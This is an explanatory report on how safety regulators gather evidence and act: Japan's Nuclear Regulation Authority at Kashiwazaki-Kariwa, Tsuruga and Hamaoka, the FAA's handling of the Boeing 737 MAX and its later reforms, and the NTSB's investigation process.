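People could dispute which decisions are "solely" technical. Releasing steam from a reactor to keep its container from bursting is a technical measure, but doing it before the nearby towns are evacuated exposes their residents to radiation. A Prime Minister could reasonably argue that the timing is not a purely technical question. Even with the clause, the NRA would still depend mostly on the operator's instruments for evidence, as its American counterpart does.

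### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and Tsuruga

TEPCO also owns Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. In September 2020 an employee entered its main control room with a colleague's identity card. The NRA later found that intruder-detection equipment had been broken for long periods without adequate substitutes. In March 2021 the NRA gave the plant its worst grade, red. In April it forbade TEPCO to move nuclear fuel there, which prevented the company from loading and starting a reactor. The NRA lifted the order in December 2023.

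The order was firm, but the NRA had been slow to act on what its staff knew. TEPCO told the staff about the identity card within a day, but they did not tell the commissioners until January 2021. By then the commissioners had approved new safety rules for the plant without knowing about the incident. In 2025 inspectors found that TEPCO had mishandled secret security documents. The NRA graded this white, its second-lowest severity grade, and scheduled extra inspections. One reactor at the plant restarted in January 2026.

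The Tsuruga case was about whether an active fault ran beneath a reactor. Japan's standards forbid important reactor buildings on top of a fault that may have moved in roughly the last 120,000 years. Japan Atomic Power applied in 2015 to restart its second reactor at Tsuruga. In 2020 the NRA noticed that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples from its boreholes without saying so. It suspended the review twice and sent its own team to examine the site. In November 2024 it rejected the application, its first rejection under the new standards, because the company could not rule out that a nearby fault was active and ran beneath the reactor.

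The law put the burden of proof on the company, so the NRA did not have to prove that the fault was active. At Davis-Besse, according to the Inspector General, US officials had in effect demanded proof of danger before they would close the plant. But Davis-Besse was running, whereas Tsuruga's reactor had been shut since 2011. Refusing a restart is easier than ordering a shutdown because it does not reduce the current electricity supply.

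### How Hamaoka's owner deceived the NRA

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands on the Pacific coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. The NRA first had to settle the strongest shaking the plant must withstand, known as the design basis ground motion. It broadly approved Chubu's figure in September 2023, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026).

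Chubu had told the NRA that it simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chose the one closest to the average. Its employees had actually picked the wave they wanted first, then selected 19 others that made it look average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that outside lawyers appointed by Chubu examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices in at least 208.

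An example with invented numbers shows why this was hard to detect. Suppose unselected simulations produce peak shaking that averages 1,000 units, with a standard deviation of 150. An employee picks a simulation that came out at 850, runs many more, keeps 19 that also average about 850 and discards the rest. The regulator receives only those 20 results, checks whether the chosen one is closest to their average, and finds that it is.

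The regulator could catch this by running its own 20 simulations. The average of 20 honest results has a standard error of 150 ÷ √20, or about 34, so 95% of such averages would fall between about 933 and 1,067. An average of 850 would be more than four standard errors too low. The regulator could also demand a record of every simulation, including those the company discarded. Checking the 20 submitted results more carefully would not help, just as rereading the operator's data did not help the inspector in the example of the 100 alarms. At Tsuruga, by contrast, the NRA could compare two versions of the company's records and examine the rock.

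The NRA learned of the fraud in February 2025 through a legal channel for reporting safety concerns. Its staff interviewed the whistleblower, who came from outside the NRA, and then met with Chubu several times, starting in May, according to The Japan News' *Japan's Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026). Chubu admitted the misconduct to the NRA in December and announced it on 5 January 2026.

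The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said it would decide what to do without waiting for Chubu's own inquiry (Associated Press, *Japan's nuclear watchdog halts plant's reactor safety screening over falsified data*, 2026). On 14 January the commissioners froze the review, ordered Chubu to explain itself by 31 March and decided to inspect the company. Chubu had expected a restart to save it about 260 billion yen a year, or roughly $1.7 billion (Kim, *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report*).

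The reactors had been shut since 2011, so the ten months between the tip and the admission put nobody in danger. If the plant had been running, the NRA would have had to decide much sooner whether one informant's account was enough to justify shutting it down.

The lawyers concluded that the falsification had begun by about 2012 and that senior managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Managers had also harshly reprimanded the application team because the review was taking so long, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear* (2026). The NRA's slow review may have prolonged the fraud but cannot have caused it, because the falsification began before the new standards existed and about two years before Chubu applied.

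In September, Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company said it would withdraw both applications and reapply after reforming itself. It submitted an improvement plan in November, as Nippon.com reported in *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

The new inspection system had given no warning of the problem with Hamaoka's earthquake simulations. For the year to March 2025, the NRA put every nuclear facility in its best category, which is for operators it expects to correct their own faults. Those grades mainly reflect how a company runs its plant, so an inspector could judge Hamaoka's maintenance correctly without knowing anything about its simulations. The NRA has said it will consider changing how it conducts reviews.

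### Three visits from the IAEA

The IAEA sends teams of foreign regulators to compare a country's system with its safety standards. The first team to review the NRA came in January 2016. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) called the NRA effective, independent and transparent, and praised how quickly it had put the lessons of Fukushima into its rules. It also told Japan to attract more competent and experienced staff, change the law to make inspections more effective, and encourage a more questioning attitude both at the NRA and in the companies it regulates. The team made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions, according to the NRA's *Self-Assessment of Regulatory Infrastructure for Safety* (2019).

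An IAEA follow-up team spent eight days in Japan in January 2020. It found that the country had strengthened inspections, but asked for more work on protecting workers from radiation and on the transport of nuclear material, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*.

The most recent IAEA team visited from 26 January to 6 February 2026, less than two weeks after the NRA froze the Hamaoka review. It had 18 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff. According to the NRA's summary of the findings, the team praised the agency's clear leadership and open decisions. It also described the meetings where the NRA reviews the results of emergency exercises with all the operators that have held them as a possible model for other countries. The team recommended that the NRA match the strictness of its regulation more consistently to the risk, and plan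 several years ahead to keep the expertise it needs for independent decisions.

The team suggested that the government give the NRA's staff more mobility and the NRA more freedom in hiring. More mobility could conflict with the no-return rule if it included posts in the ministries that promote nuclear power. The 2016 team had also raised the shortage of expertise. In September 2026 the NRA adopted a personnel strategy to deal with the ageing of its technical staff, according to Japan's nuclear industry association (JAIF 2026).

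These reviews are better evidence about laws and procedures than about judgment. In 2007 an IAEA team found that NISA was effectively independent of the part of METI that promoted nuclear power, but the accident four years later showed that this independence had meant little in practice.

### Has the NRA resisted capture, or is it too cautious?

The political scientist Florentine Koppenborg argues in *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance* (2023) that the NRA resisted capture. Governments after 2012 wanted to restart reactors quickly. The old alliance of ministry, ruling party and power companies had usually prevailed, but Koppenborg holds that the reforms took control of safety away from it. The NRA imposed expensive standards and kept to them, which raised the cost of nuclear power and slowed the restarts.

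Official policy left the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) room to act. The government has committed to follow the NRA's judgment on whether a plant meets the standards, according to the NRA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan* (2022). The NRA also holds its review meetings in public and broadcasts them online, so anyone pressing it to relax a requirement would have to do so in front of the press or explain an unexpected change of course.

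Companies and many politicians complain that the NRA is slow and treats small risks like large ones. Its official target for a review is two years. The first Sendai permit took about 14 months, but the third reactor at Tomari, in Hokkaido, waited 12 years, until July 2025. Some critics blame the delays on the commissioners examining applications in detail themselves, which US commissioners mostly leave to staff.

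| | Reactors with a permit under the new standards | Reactors restarted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 5 | 2 |
| March 2022 | 17 | 10 |
| March 2026 | 18 | 15 |

The first row comes from the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Outline of Nuclear Regulation of Japan* (2015). Japan had 54 reactors before 2011. Companies have applied for permits for 27 reactors in all, and nine of these had no permit in March 2026. The NRA had rejected one, frozen the reviews of two at Hamaoka, and not yet decided on the other six.

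These figures support part of the complaint. Only one reactor gained a permit between March 2022 and March 2026, which is very slow even for difficult geology. But restarts also depend on construction work, the agreement of local governments and sometimes the courts, which is why three reactors with permits were still shut. Some reviews took longer because the companies supplied bad evidence. If the NRA had reviewed Hamaoka faster, it would have approved the false figure sooner.

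The criticism that the NRA regulates disproportionately has more support, because the NRA partly accepts it. While preparing for the 2026 IAEA visit, the NRA concluded that its licensing rules should depend more on how much each matter affects safety, and that it must review applications more efficiently as staff become scarcer. In 2026, JAIF reported recommendations for the same approach and for longer intervals between periodic inspections where risk assessments allow. Spending less time on minor changes could free engineers to run their own earthquake simulations. Less frequent inspections would also save effort, but the NRA would see less for itself.

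Koppenborg's case is weakest on the age of reactors. The 2012 reforms limited a reactor's life to 40 years in principle, with one possible extension of up to 20 more. In 2022 the government decided to let plants run longer by not counting time they had spent shut. The NRA's staff discussed the change with METI officials before the commissioners had discussed it in public. In February 2023 the commissioners approved new checks on ageing reactors by four votes to one, and the limit itself moved to a law that METI administers. The dissenting commissioner, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said the change rested on no new scientific finding and did not improve safety. The majority considered the permitted lifetime a matter of energy policy. The NRA can still refuse to let an old reactor run if it fails the new checks, but METI has regained control of a limit that the Diet adopted as a safety measure.

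The NRA has not faced another accident on the scale of Fukushima. The closest it has come to a rapid decision on whether to stop a running reactor was in April 2016, when strong earthquakes struck Kumamoto, north-east of the Sendai plant. Both of Sendai's reactors were running, and many people wanted them shut down as a precaution. The commissioners held a special meeting on 18 April and decided there was no scientific reason to stop them. The shaking measured at the plant had been far below the level that triggers an automatic shutdown, and the reactors continued to run safely.

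In that case the measurements were clear and nothing at the plant had broken. The NRA has not yet made such a decision when instruments were damaged, the operator might have been wrong and the Prime Minister disagreed with it.

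## Why did the FAA ground the 737 MAX after other regulators, and what did the reforms change?

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people. China had grounded the aircraft two days earlier and the European Union the day before. The FAA was waiting for flight data that would connect the two accidents. It had made a more harmful decision in December 2018, when it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared a software fix, even though its own engineers estimated that the aircraft would crash about 15 more times without one. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. In July 2026 the FAA returned the final approval of new aircraft to those employees, having taken it over after the crashes.

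### How Boeing employees make findings for the FAA

An airliner needs three approvals before it carries passengers: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a Congressional Research Service study, reports that the FAA had delegated authority to Boeing in all three areas.

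US aviation authorities have relied on private individuals to inspect and test aircraft since the 1920s. The FAA long appointed company employees one by one as its representatives. Under rules adopted in 2005, it can instead authorise a whole company, which sets up a unit of its own staff to make findings. The FAA calls this arrangement Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). At Boeing it works as follows:

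1. The FAA sets the safety standards and decides which findings to delegate.
2. Boeing's design engineers produce the analyses and tests meant to show that a part meets a standard.
3. Members of Boeing's ODA unit, known as designees, check this evidence and make the finding in the FAA's name.
4. An FAA office in the Seattle area audits the unit. The FAA can reverse a finding or withdraw the delegation at any time.

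Legally, designees act for the FAA while they do this work, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, almost 40% of the designees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

Elias puts the staff of the FAA's Seattle office at about 40. Boeing's unit had roughly 1,500 members around the time of the crashes, or about 37 designees for each FAA overseer. The ratio is approximate because the two counts come from different years. It also overstates the FAA's capacity for oversight, because its staff had to do their own certification work as well as oversee Boeing's.

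The FAA could not do all the certification work itself. View from the Wing's travel blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. A committee that the transportation secretary appointed after the crashes recommended keeping delegation, as long as designees were completely independent when they acted for the FAA. Delegating routine findings also gives the FAA's engineers more time for new and dangerous features, if they know which features those are.

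Two months after the second crash, the FAA (2019) told Congress that it made all the key decisions in certifying an aircraft. That claim is hard to reconcile with the history of the software involved in both crashes.

### What MCAS did, and what the FAA didn't know

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. A pilot could use a switch to counteract MCAS, but five seconds later it would push the nose down again if the sensor still read high.

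The aircraft had two of these sensors, and MCAS used only one. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the sensor connected to MCAS showed the nose about 75 degrees up, while the other showed a normal climb. In both accidents a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a change to an existing system, so the FAA paid it little attention. In March 2016, soon after the first test flight, Boeing redesigned MCAS to work at low speeds and to move the stabiliser about four times as far. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports the Transportation Department inspector general's finding that Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents describing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training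 did not.

That September the FAA delegated approval of the flight control computer, including the MCAS logic, to Boeing. Its own engineers did not know at the time how powerful the software had become, partly because Boeing had not told them and partly because some FAA employees had the information but it did not reach the colleagues who needed it.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017 but did not receive a full explanation of MCAS until January 2019, after the first crash. Its engineers then wrote a report on the original certification. According to The Columbian, they concluded that Boeing's information was too unclear and incomplete for an independent reviewer to understand how MCAS worked. FAA managers were still reviewing the report when the second aircraft crashed.

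Neither Boeing nor the FAA found that Boeing had broken a certification rule. Boeing analysed possible failures of MCAS before redesigning it but did not repeat the analysis afterwards, which the rules apparently allowed. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

### The risk estimate of December 2018

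The first crash, of Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia, killed all 189 people on board on 29 October 2018. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down, without naming MCAS. Its engineers then estimated the danger that remained, using a standard FAA method called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). In simplified form, the calculation was:

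expected crashes = flights the fleet will make × chance that a faulty sensor triggers MCAS on a flight × chance that the pilots fail to respond in time

The engineers assumed that one crew in 100 would fail and that a crash would kill everyone on board and some people on the ground. On these assumptions, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes in 30 years without a fix, killing over 2,900 people. Elias adds that the expected death rate was 2.68 per million flight hours, about 27 times the FAA's limit.

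The assumption about how pilots would react was the weak point. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic. The FAA had little evidence of its own to replace the assumption. According to HSToday's summary of a 2023 inspector general report, the agency lacked measured data on how pilots react in abnormal situations.

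The decision to keep flying looks less strange when the risk is calculated only for the months before Boeing's fix was due, rather than over the fleet's lifetime. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Boeing was due to deliver the fix by July 2019, eight months away. The MAX fleet had reached 387 aircraft by March, and a fleet of that size would accumulate about 258 aircraft-years in eight months. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a crash before the fix arrived was therefore only about 2.7%.

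But the Lion Air crash was itself a reason to doubt those assumptions. By then the fleet had grown from nothing to about 240 aircraft in 17 months, and had accumulated roughly 170 aircraft-years of service. If the FAA's figures were right, the chance of such a crash so soon was less than 2%. The formula multiplies its terms, so an error in one changes the result by the same factor. If one crew in ten failed instead of one in 100, the lifetime total would be about 150 crashes, and the chance of one before July would be almost one in four. That chance would have justified a halt in the example of the 100 alarms.

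FAA officials accepted that MCAS needed a redesign but thought the directive to pilots would control the risk until July. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's investigators that pilots are part of the system and the FAA relies on them. On 14 February 2019 he and his colleagues told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air accident was a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes.

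The engineers had presented their estimate to a review board in Seattle on 11 December. Bahrami later said he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA would not tell the committee which other senior officials had known about the estimate. The agency had an independent warning that apparently had not reached the person responsible for acting on it.

Later reviews criticised the method as well as the decision. The inspector general found that the FAA had not updated its guidance on these assessments in more than ten years and that its engineers did not all receive the same training. The National Academy of Sciences also found gaps in TARAM and made 13 recommendations, according to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

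### 10 to 13 March 2019

On Sunday 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

On 11 March, China and Indonesia grounded the MAX. The FAA received preliminary flight data that day, but its staff struggled to interpret them. According to Airlinerwatch (2023), which reported on the inspector general's review of FAA emails, the data lacked the detail needed for a comparison with the Lion Air flight. FAA officials also received information about how the crew had configured the aircraft, which suggested that MCAS might not be to blame. The agency let the MAX keep flying and told foreign regulators that it expected to require Boeing's design changes by April.

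On 12 March, the European Union, Britain and several other countries grounded the 737 MAX. The FAA announced that its review had so far found no systemic problem and no basis for grounding the aircraft.

Canada grounded the MAX on the morning of 13 March, citing satellite data, and the FAA followed that afternoon. Airliners constantly broadcast their position and altitude, and the company Aireon collects these signals by satellite. After specialists refined the raw signals from the Ethiopian flight, its path showed climbs and descents like those of the Lion Air flight. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage that showed the stabiliser was in a nose-down position. The FAA cited both pieces of evidence in its order.

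Some FAA engineers wanted to ground the aircraft sooner because the two accidents looked alike. The inspector general found that one engineer had drafted an estimate of a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The engineer never finished the draft, and managers did not review it, because detailed flight data were missing.

China and the EU had less information than the FAA about MCAS and the risk it posed, but they grounded the MAX as a precaution because two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed within five months, both soon after take-off. The FAA wanted evidence of a common cause first, much as NRC officials had wanted proof of danger at Davis-Besse. Foreign regulators also had an easier choice in one respect, because they had not certified the MAX and so had no earlier judgment of their own to overturn.

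The satellite data were good independent evidence because they came from neither Boeing nor the airline. Waiting two days for them caused no deaths, but the FAA had let the plane keep flying for months after the first crash, and 157 people died in the second. The inspector general recommended that the FAA write down how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet, and the agency agreed.

The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists seven safety issues that came to light during the investigations. This time the FAA decided for itself whether the design changes met its rules instead of delegating those findings to Boeing, but Boeing could still affect the evidence behind them. The majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded in a 2020 report that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS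 failure.

### The 2020 Act

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It repealed targets, set only two years earlier, that had pushed the FAA to certify aircraft faster and delegate as much as it could. It also banned giving FAA employees bonuses for meeting certification deadlines.

The table lists the main reforms. Most of its last column comes from the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency's own account up to November 2024. The entry on hiring comes from 2025 testimony to Congress by FAA officials Baker, Mcintosh and Heibeck, in *FAA Reauthorization Act Of 2024*.

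| Reform | What the law requires | What the FAA reports |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of designees | From 2022, the FAA must accept or reject each nominee within 30 days | It told its staff in October 2021 to review all new nominees at companies that certify designs |
| Limits on delegation | The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates a system's safety assessment | It delegates less, and it has independent experts reviewing Boeing's new 777X |
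| Disclosure | Manufacturers must report safety-critical design information and keep it up to date, or pay up to $1 million per violation | It published draft guidance in 2023 |
| Protection from pressure | Supervisors may not threaten designees or give them other work that interferes with their findings | Since September 2022, companies must investigate every complaint and report the result |
| Expert review | A panel of 24 must examine safety culture and delegation at manufacturers | It appointed the panel in January 2023 and accepted all 53 recommendations |
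| Technical staff | Congress authorised $27 million a year for 2021 to 2023 to recruit and keep specialists | It uses faster hiring procedures for safety inspectors |

Of the reforms, the duty to disclose bears most directly on MCAS. Boeing would now have to tell the FAA about a redesign like that of March 2016, and the FAA must check at several stages whether a system is new enough to need closer study. A $1 million fine is small compared with the price of an airliner, but the law also allows penalties against individuals who knowingly make false statements. But disclosure would not have solved the FAA's internal problem, because some of its staff already knew of the change. The agency has since widened its use of independent expert boards, whose duties can include checking whether the right FAA offices took part in a review.

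Approving designees gives the FAA a say in who acts for it, but not in what they find. Nominees may start work while the FAA considers them, if the company has approved safeguards. If the FAA then rejects someone, it must review everything that person did in the meantime. These reviews take time from the small staff that oversees Boeing.

The evidence on employer pressure is mixed. In February 2021 the inspector general warned that Boeing's designees still lacked enough independence and that the FAA's reforms might not fix this. Boeing later reorganised the unit, and in 2024 the expert panel concluded that the new structure reduced the opportunities for interference but still left room for retaliation, for example over pay. The FAA's rules let designees go directly to its officials, but designees must still be willing to do so against their employer.

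Congress wanted the expert panel in place within 30 days, but the FAA took two years to set it up. The panel could visit sites, read company records and interview staff if a majority of its members voted to. But it could only make recommendations, and 44 of the 53 it made were for Boeing to carry out.

Staffing is the area where improvement is least clear. The FAA can now make job offers to qualified inspectors on the spot. But the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025) cites reports that about 1,200 employees, some 3% of the agency, would leave that year under incentive schemes. Inspectors were not eligible, but the departures could include senior technical experts, whom the FAA would need in order to question a manufacturer's assumptions.

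### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not use. Everyone survived. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing.

The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. It acted much faster than in 2019, but the decision was also much easier. Everyone could see what had failed and that the pilots had nothing to do with it, and mechanics could check each aircraft within hours. Because the FAA did not have to judge an uncertain risk in software it barely understood, the episode is weak evidence of whether it would now act sooner on an estimate like the one from December 2018.

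Later that month the FAA capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. The cap put pressure on Boeing without stopping the factory or the airlines, and the FAA could keep it in place until it was satisfied with the quality of production. The agency also set out to increase its inspectors at Boeing and its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, from about two dozen to 55. A six-week audit found that both companies had repeatedly failed to follow quality-control requirements.

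The 2020 Act had concentrated on design, but the Alaska accident involved a manufacturing fault. Since November 2019, only FAA employees had issued airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, a task the FAA had taken away from Boeing. The FAA itself had therefore declared the Alaska aircraft safe about two months before the accident. By the time of that final check, the cabin lining covers the door plug. An independent inspector at the end of the production line can no longer see many of the mistakes made earlier.

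Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspection. In this case even a careful auditor would have struggled, because Boeing had no record of its employees removing the door plug.

The FAA had also misjudged how far Boeing had recovered. View from the Wing recounts that in August 2023 FAA officials tried to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again, an attempt that the accident ended five months later. The inspector general later found that the officials had used no objective criteria. At the time, 737 inspections were turning up more problems, and the case for restoring Boeing's authority over the larger 787 rested on only three inspections.

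### Delegation in late 2026

The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA in May 2025 for three years. From late September, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787 in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) announced in July that its inspections and Boeing's had produced comparable findings over eight months, and from 20 July it let Boeing issue all the certificates for both models.

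This was a better test than the one in 2023 because it compared Boeing's inspectors with the FAA's on aircraft from the same factories. But as with the nuclear inspection records that Feinstein studied, similar findings do not show how much both groups missed. Neither group would find a missing bolt behind a cabin wall, for example. Boeing's inspectors also knew about the comparison, so they may behave differently now that it has ended.

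The FAA argues that its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of manufacturing and find risks sooner. That fits the lesson of the door plug better than a final check does, if the FAA moves the inspection hours there instead of cutting them. Werner (2026), in *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe*, reports that the production cap has risen from 38 aircraft a month to 47. In April 2025, the FAA issued guidance on how inspectors should reassess risk when a factory changes its pace and when they should add audits.

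In other areas, the FAA is delegating more. In November 2025 the NBAA (2025), a business aviation trade association, welcomed an order that extends ODA to some certification of pilots and other aviation personnel. It argued that this would help because the FAA is short of resources and some operators wait a long time for an inspector to conduct a pilot check.

The July decision covers finished aircraft, and Boeing still needs the FAA's approval for new designs. By October 2026, the largest version of the MAX, the 737 MAX 10, was close to approval. Ostrower reported in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10* that approval could come within about a week of their final meeting.

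## What can the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board establish without power to order anything?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, and the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants. Both can demand evidence from a company and publicly blame the company or its regulator, but neither can ground an aircraft or shut a refinery. Recipients adopt most of the NTSB's recommendations, some within days and others after more than a decade. The CSB has almost the same legal powers but has found it much harder to get federal rules changed.

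### Why Congress separated the investigators from the regulator

The NTSB began work in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. A crash can expose a weakness in the FAA's rules or supervision, so the investigators might have to blame their own department. In 1974 Congress made the board a separate agency. It reasoned that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*.

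The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #61* points out that the NRC investigates accidents in which its own rules or oversight may have played a part. US nuclear regulation still has this conflict of interest, which Congress removed from transport. After Davis-Besse, the harshest findings about the NRC came from its Inspector General and Congress's auditors.

Separation gave the NTSB no power over the FAA. In June 1972 a cargo door came off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario, and the next month the NTSB recommended changes to the door's lock. The head of the FAA accepted an informal promise from the manufacturer instead of issuing an order. In March 1974, near Paris, the same kind of door came off a DC-10 that had not received all the promised changes, and the crash killed 346 people. The law Congress passed later that year would not have prevented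 this, because the FAA could still decline a recommendation.

### From the crash site to a public vote

The NTSB sends a "Go Team" to a major accident. An investigator in charge runs the inquiry, and other NTSB specialists each lead a group on one subject, such as engines or air traffic control. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* allows for more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen organisations. One of the five board members goes too, as the main spokesperson.

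Federal rules require an airline to preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and relevant records until the NTSB takes custody of them. NTSB staff can enter the site, test components and copy files. If a company refuses to hand something over, the board can issue a subpoena, which a federal court can enforce. Staff read the recorders and examine broken parts in the board's own laboratories. The manufacturer therefore cannot choose which wreckage the investigators see, but it still knows much more than they do about how the parts should work.

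The NTSB gets that knowledge through the party system, in which it brings the organisations involved in an accident into the fact-finding. The parties to the inquiry into the Washington midair collision of January 2025 included the airline, the Army, the FAA, the manufacturers, and the pilots' and controllers' unions, according to the Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*. The FAA takes part by law in every aviation inquiry, while the NTSB chooses the other parties and can remove them.

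Each participant from a company or union signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which sets out the terms. Parties may not withhold relevant information, and they need permission to share what they learn with colleagues outside the inquiry. They may not comment publicly on the cause until the board adopts its final report. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part. At the site, the investigator in charge usually meets the parties at the end of each day to review the evidence, and they may discuss whether it calls for an urgent recommendation. Before leaving the site, the members of each group sign its notes, and anyone who disagrees with an entry writes the objection in the notes. This makes it hard for a manufacturer to keep out a fact that the pilots' union also saw.

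The arrangement also helps in a crisis because a manufacturer whose engineers take part in the investigation learns about a fault at once. If the investigator in charge agrees, the manufacturer can warn other airlines or begin a repair long before the final report.

The parties leave the investigation before the analysis begins. They may submit their own view of the cause, which goes into the public file, but NTSB staff write the draft report. In major cases the board members debate the draft at a public meeting where the parties may not speak, and then vote on the probable cause. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives 12 to 24 months as the usual target for finishing an investigation.

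Parties have tried to influence that vote. In November 2001 American Airlines flight 587 lost its tail fin over New York after its pilot moved the rudder violently back and forth. The NTSB's chair at the time later said that the airline and Airbus, which built the aircraft, had put intense pressure on board members. She maintained that such lobbying had delayed investigations but not changed their results. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) notes that a divided board reordered the causes its staff had proposed, giving more weight to the rudder's design and less to the airline's pilot training. The majority may have had a good reason, since the new recommendations concerned the design, so people outside the board cannot easily tell whether the lobbying mattered.

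### The duty to answer and the limits in court

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. The Secretary can accept all of it, accept part or refuse, but must propose a timetable for anything accepted and give detailed reasons for anything refused. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the reply together, so Congress and reporters can look up a refusal after another accident. This law does not require manufacturers or the Army to answer.

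Congress also kept the board's conclusions out of lawsuits by barring the use of any part of a board report as evidence in civil actions for damages. Lawyers can still use the separate factual reports that investigators write. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* reports that a federal court in Washington state struck out a board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

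Without the ban, a finding of probable cause could almost decide a case worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so companies would have more reason to fight the investigators. The ban reduces that incentive but does not remove it, because the facts still reach the jury and a party's employees have helped to gather them.

### What the acceptance rate measures

By August 2024 the NTSB had issued more than 15,500 recommendations and closed over 12,700 of them. Recipients had carried out 82% of the closed recommendations, or about 10,400, which is roughly two-thirds of all those issued. The NTSB had closed about 2,300 others without the recommended action being taken, and about 2,800 were still open.

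These figures are impressive for an agency that cannot order anything, but they count a recommendation adopted after many years the same as one adopted within a week. TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York in July 1996 when vapour in a fuel tank ignited. That December, the NTSB asked the FAA to reduce flammable vapour in airliners' fuel tanks. The FAA issued its final rule in 2008, more than eleven years later.

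An investigative agency can also get more of its recommendations accepted by asking for less. In the early 2000s the NTSB began working with transport regulators while drafting recommendations, to make them easier to carry out. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics feared that this would weaken the recommendations.

A regulator can also have good reason to reject a recommendation. The NTSB wanted airlines to require child seats for children under two. The FAA objected that some families would drive rather than buy an extra ticket, and driving is more dangerous than flying. The FAA has to weigh such effects before it imposes a rule. Because the NTSB does not, it is freer to say that something is unsafe, but its recommendation may leave out part of what a regulator needs to know.

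### RAND's criticism of the party system

The TWA 800 investigation also raised doubts about the parties. The NTSB wanted to know whether air-conditioning equipment near the 747's fuel tank could have heated the vapour inside. Boeing said it had no study of the question, but it had done one on the military version of the aircraft. Getting that study took three years and involved a senator, Congress's auditors and a freedom of information request, according to Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999). Boeing blamed a misunderstanding between its civil and military divisions.

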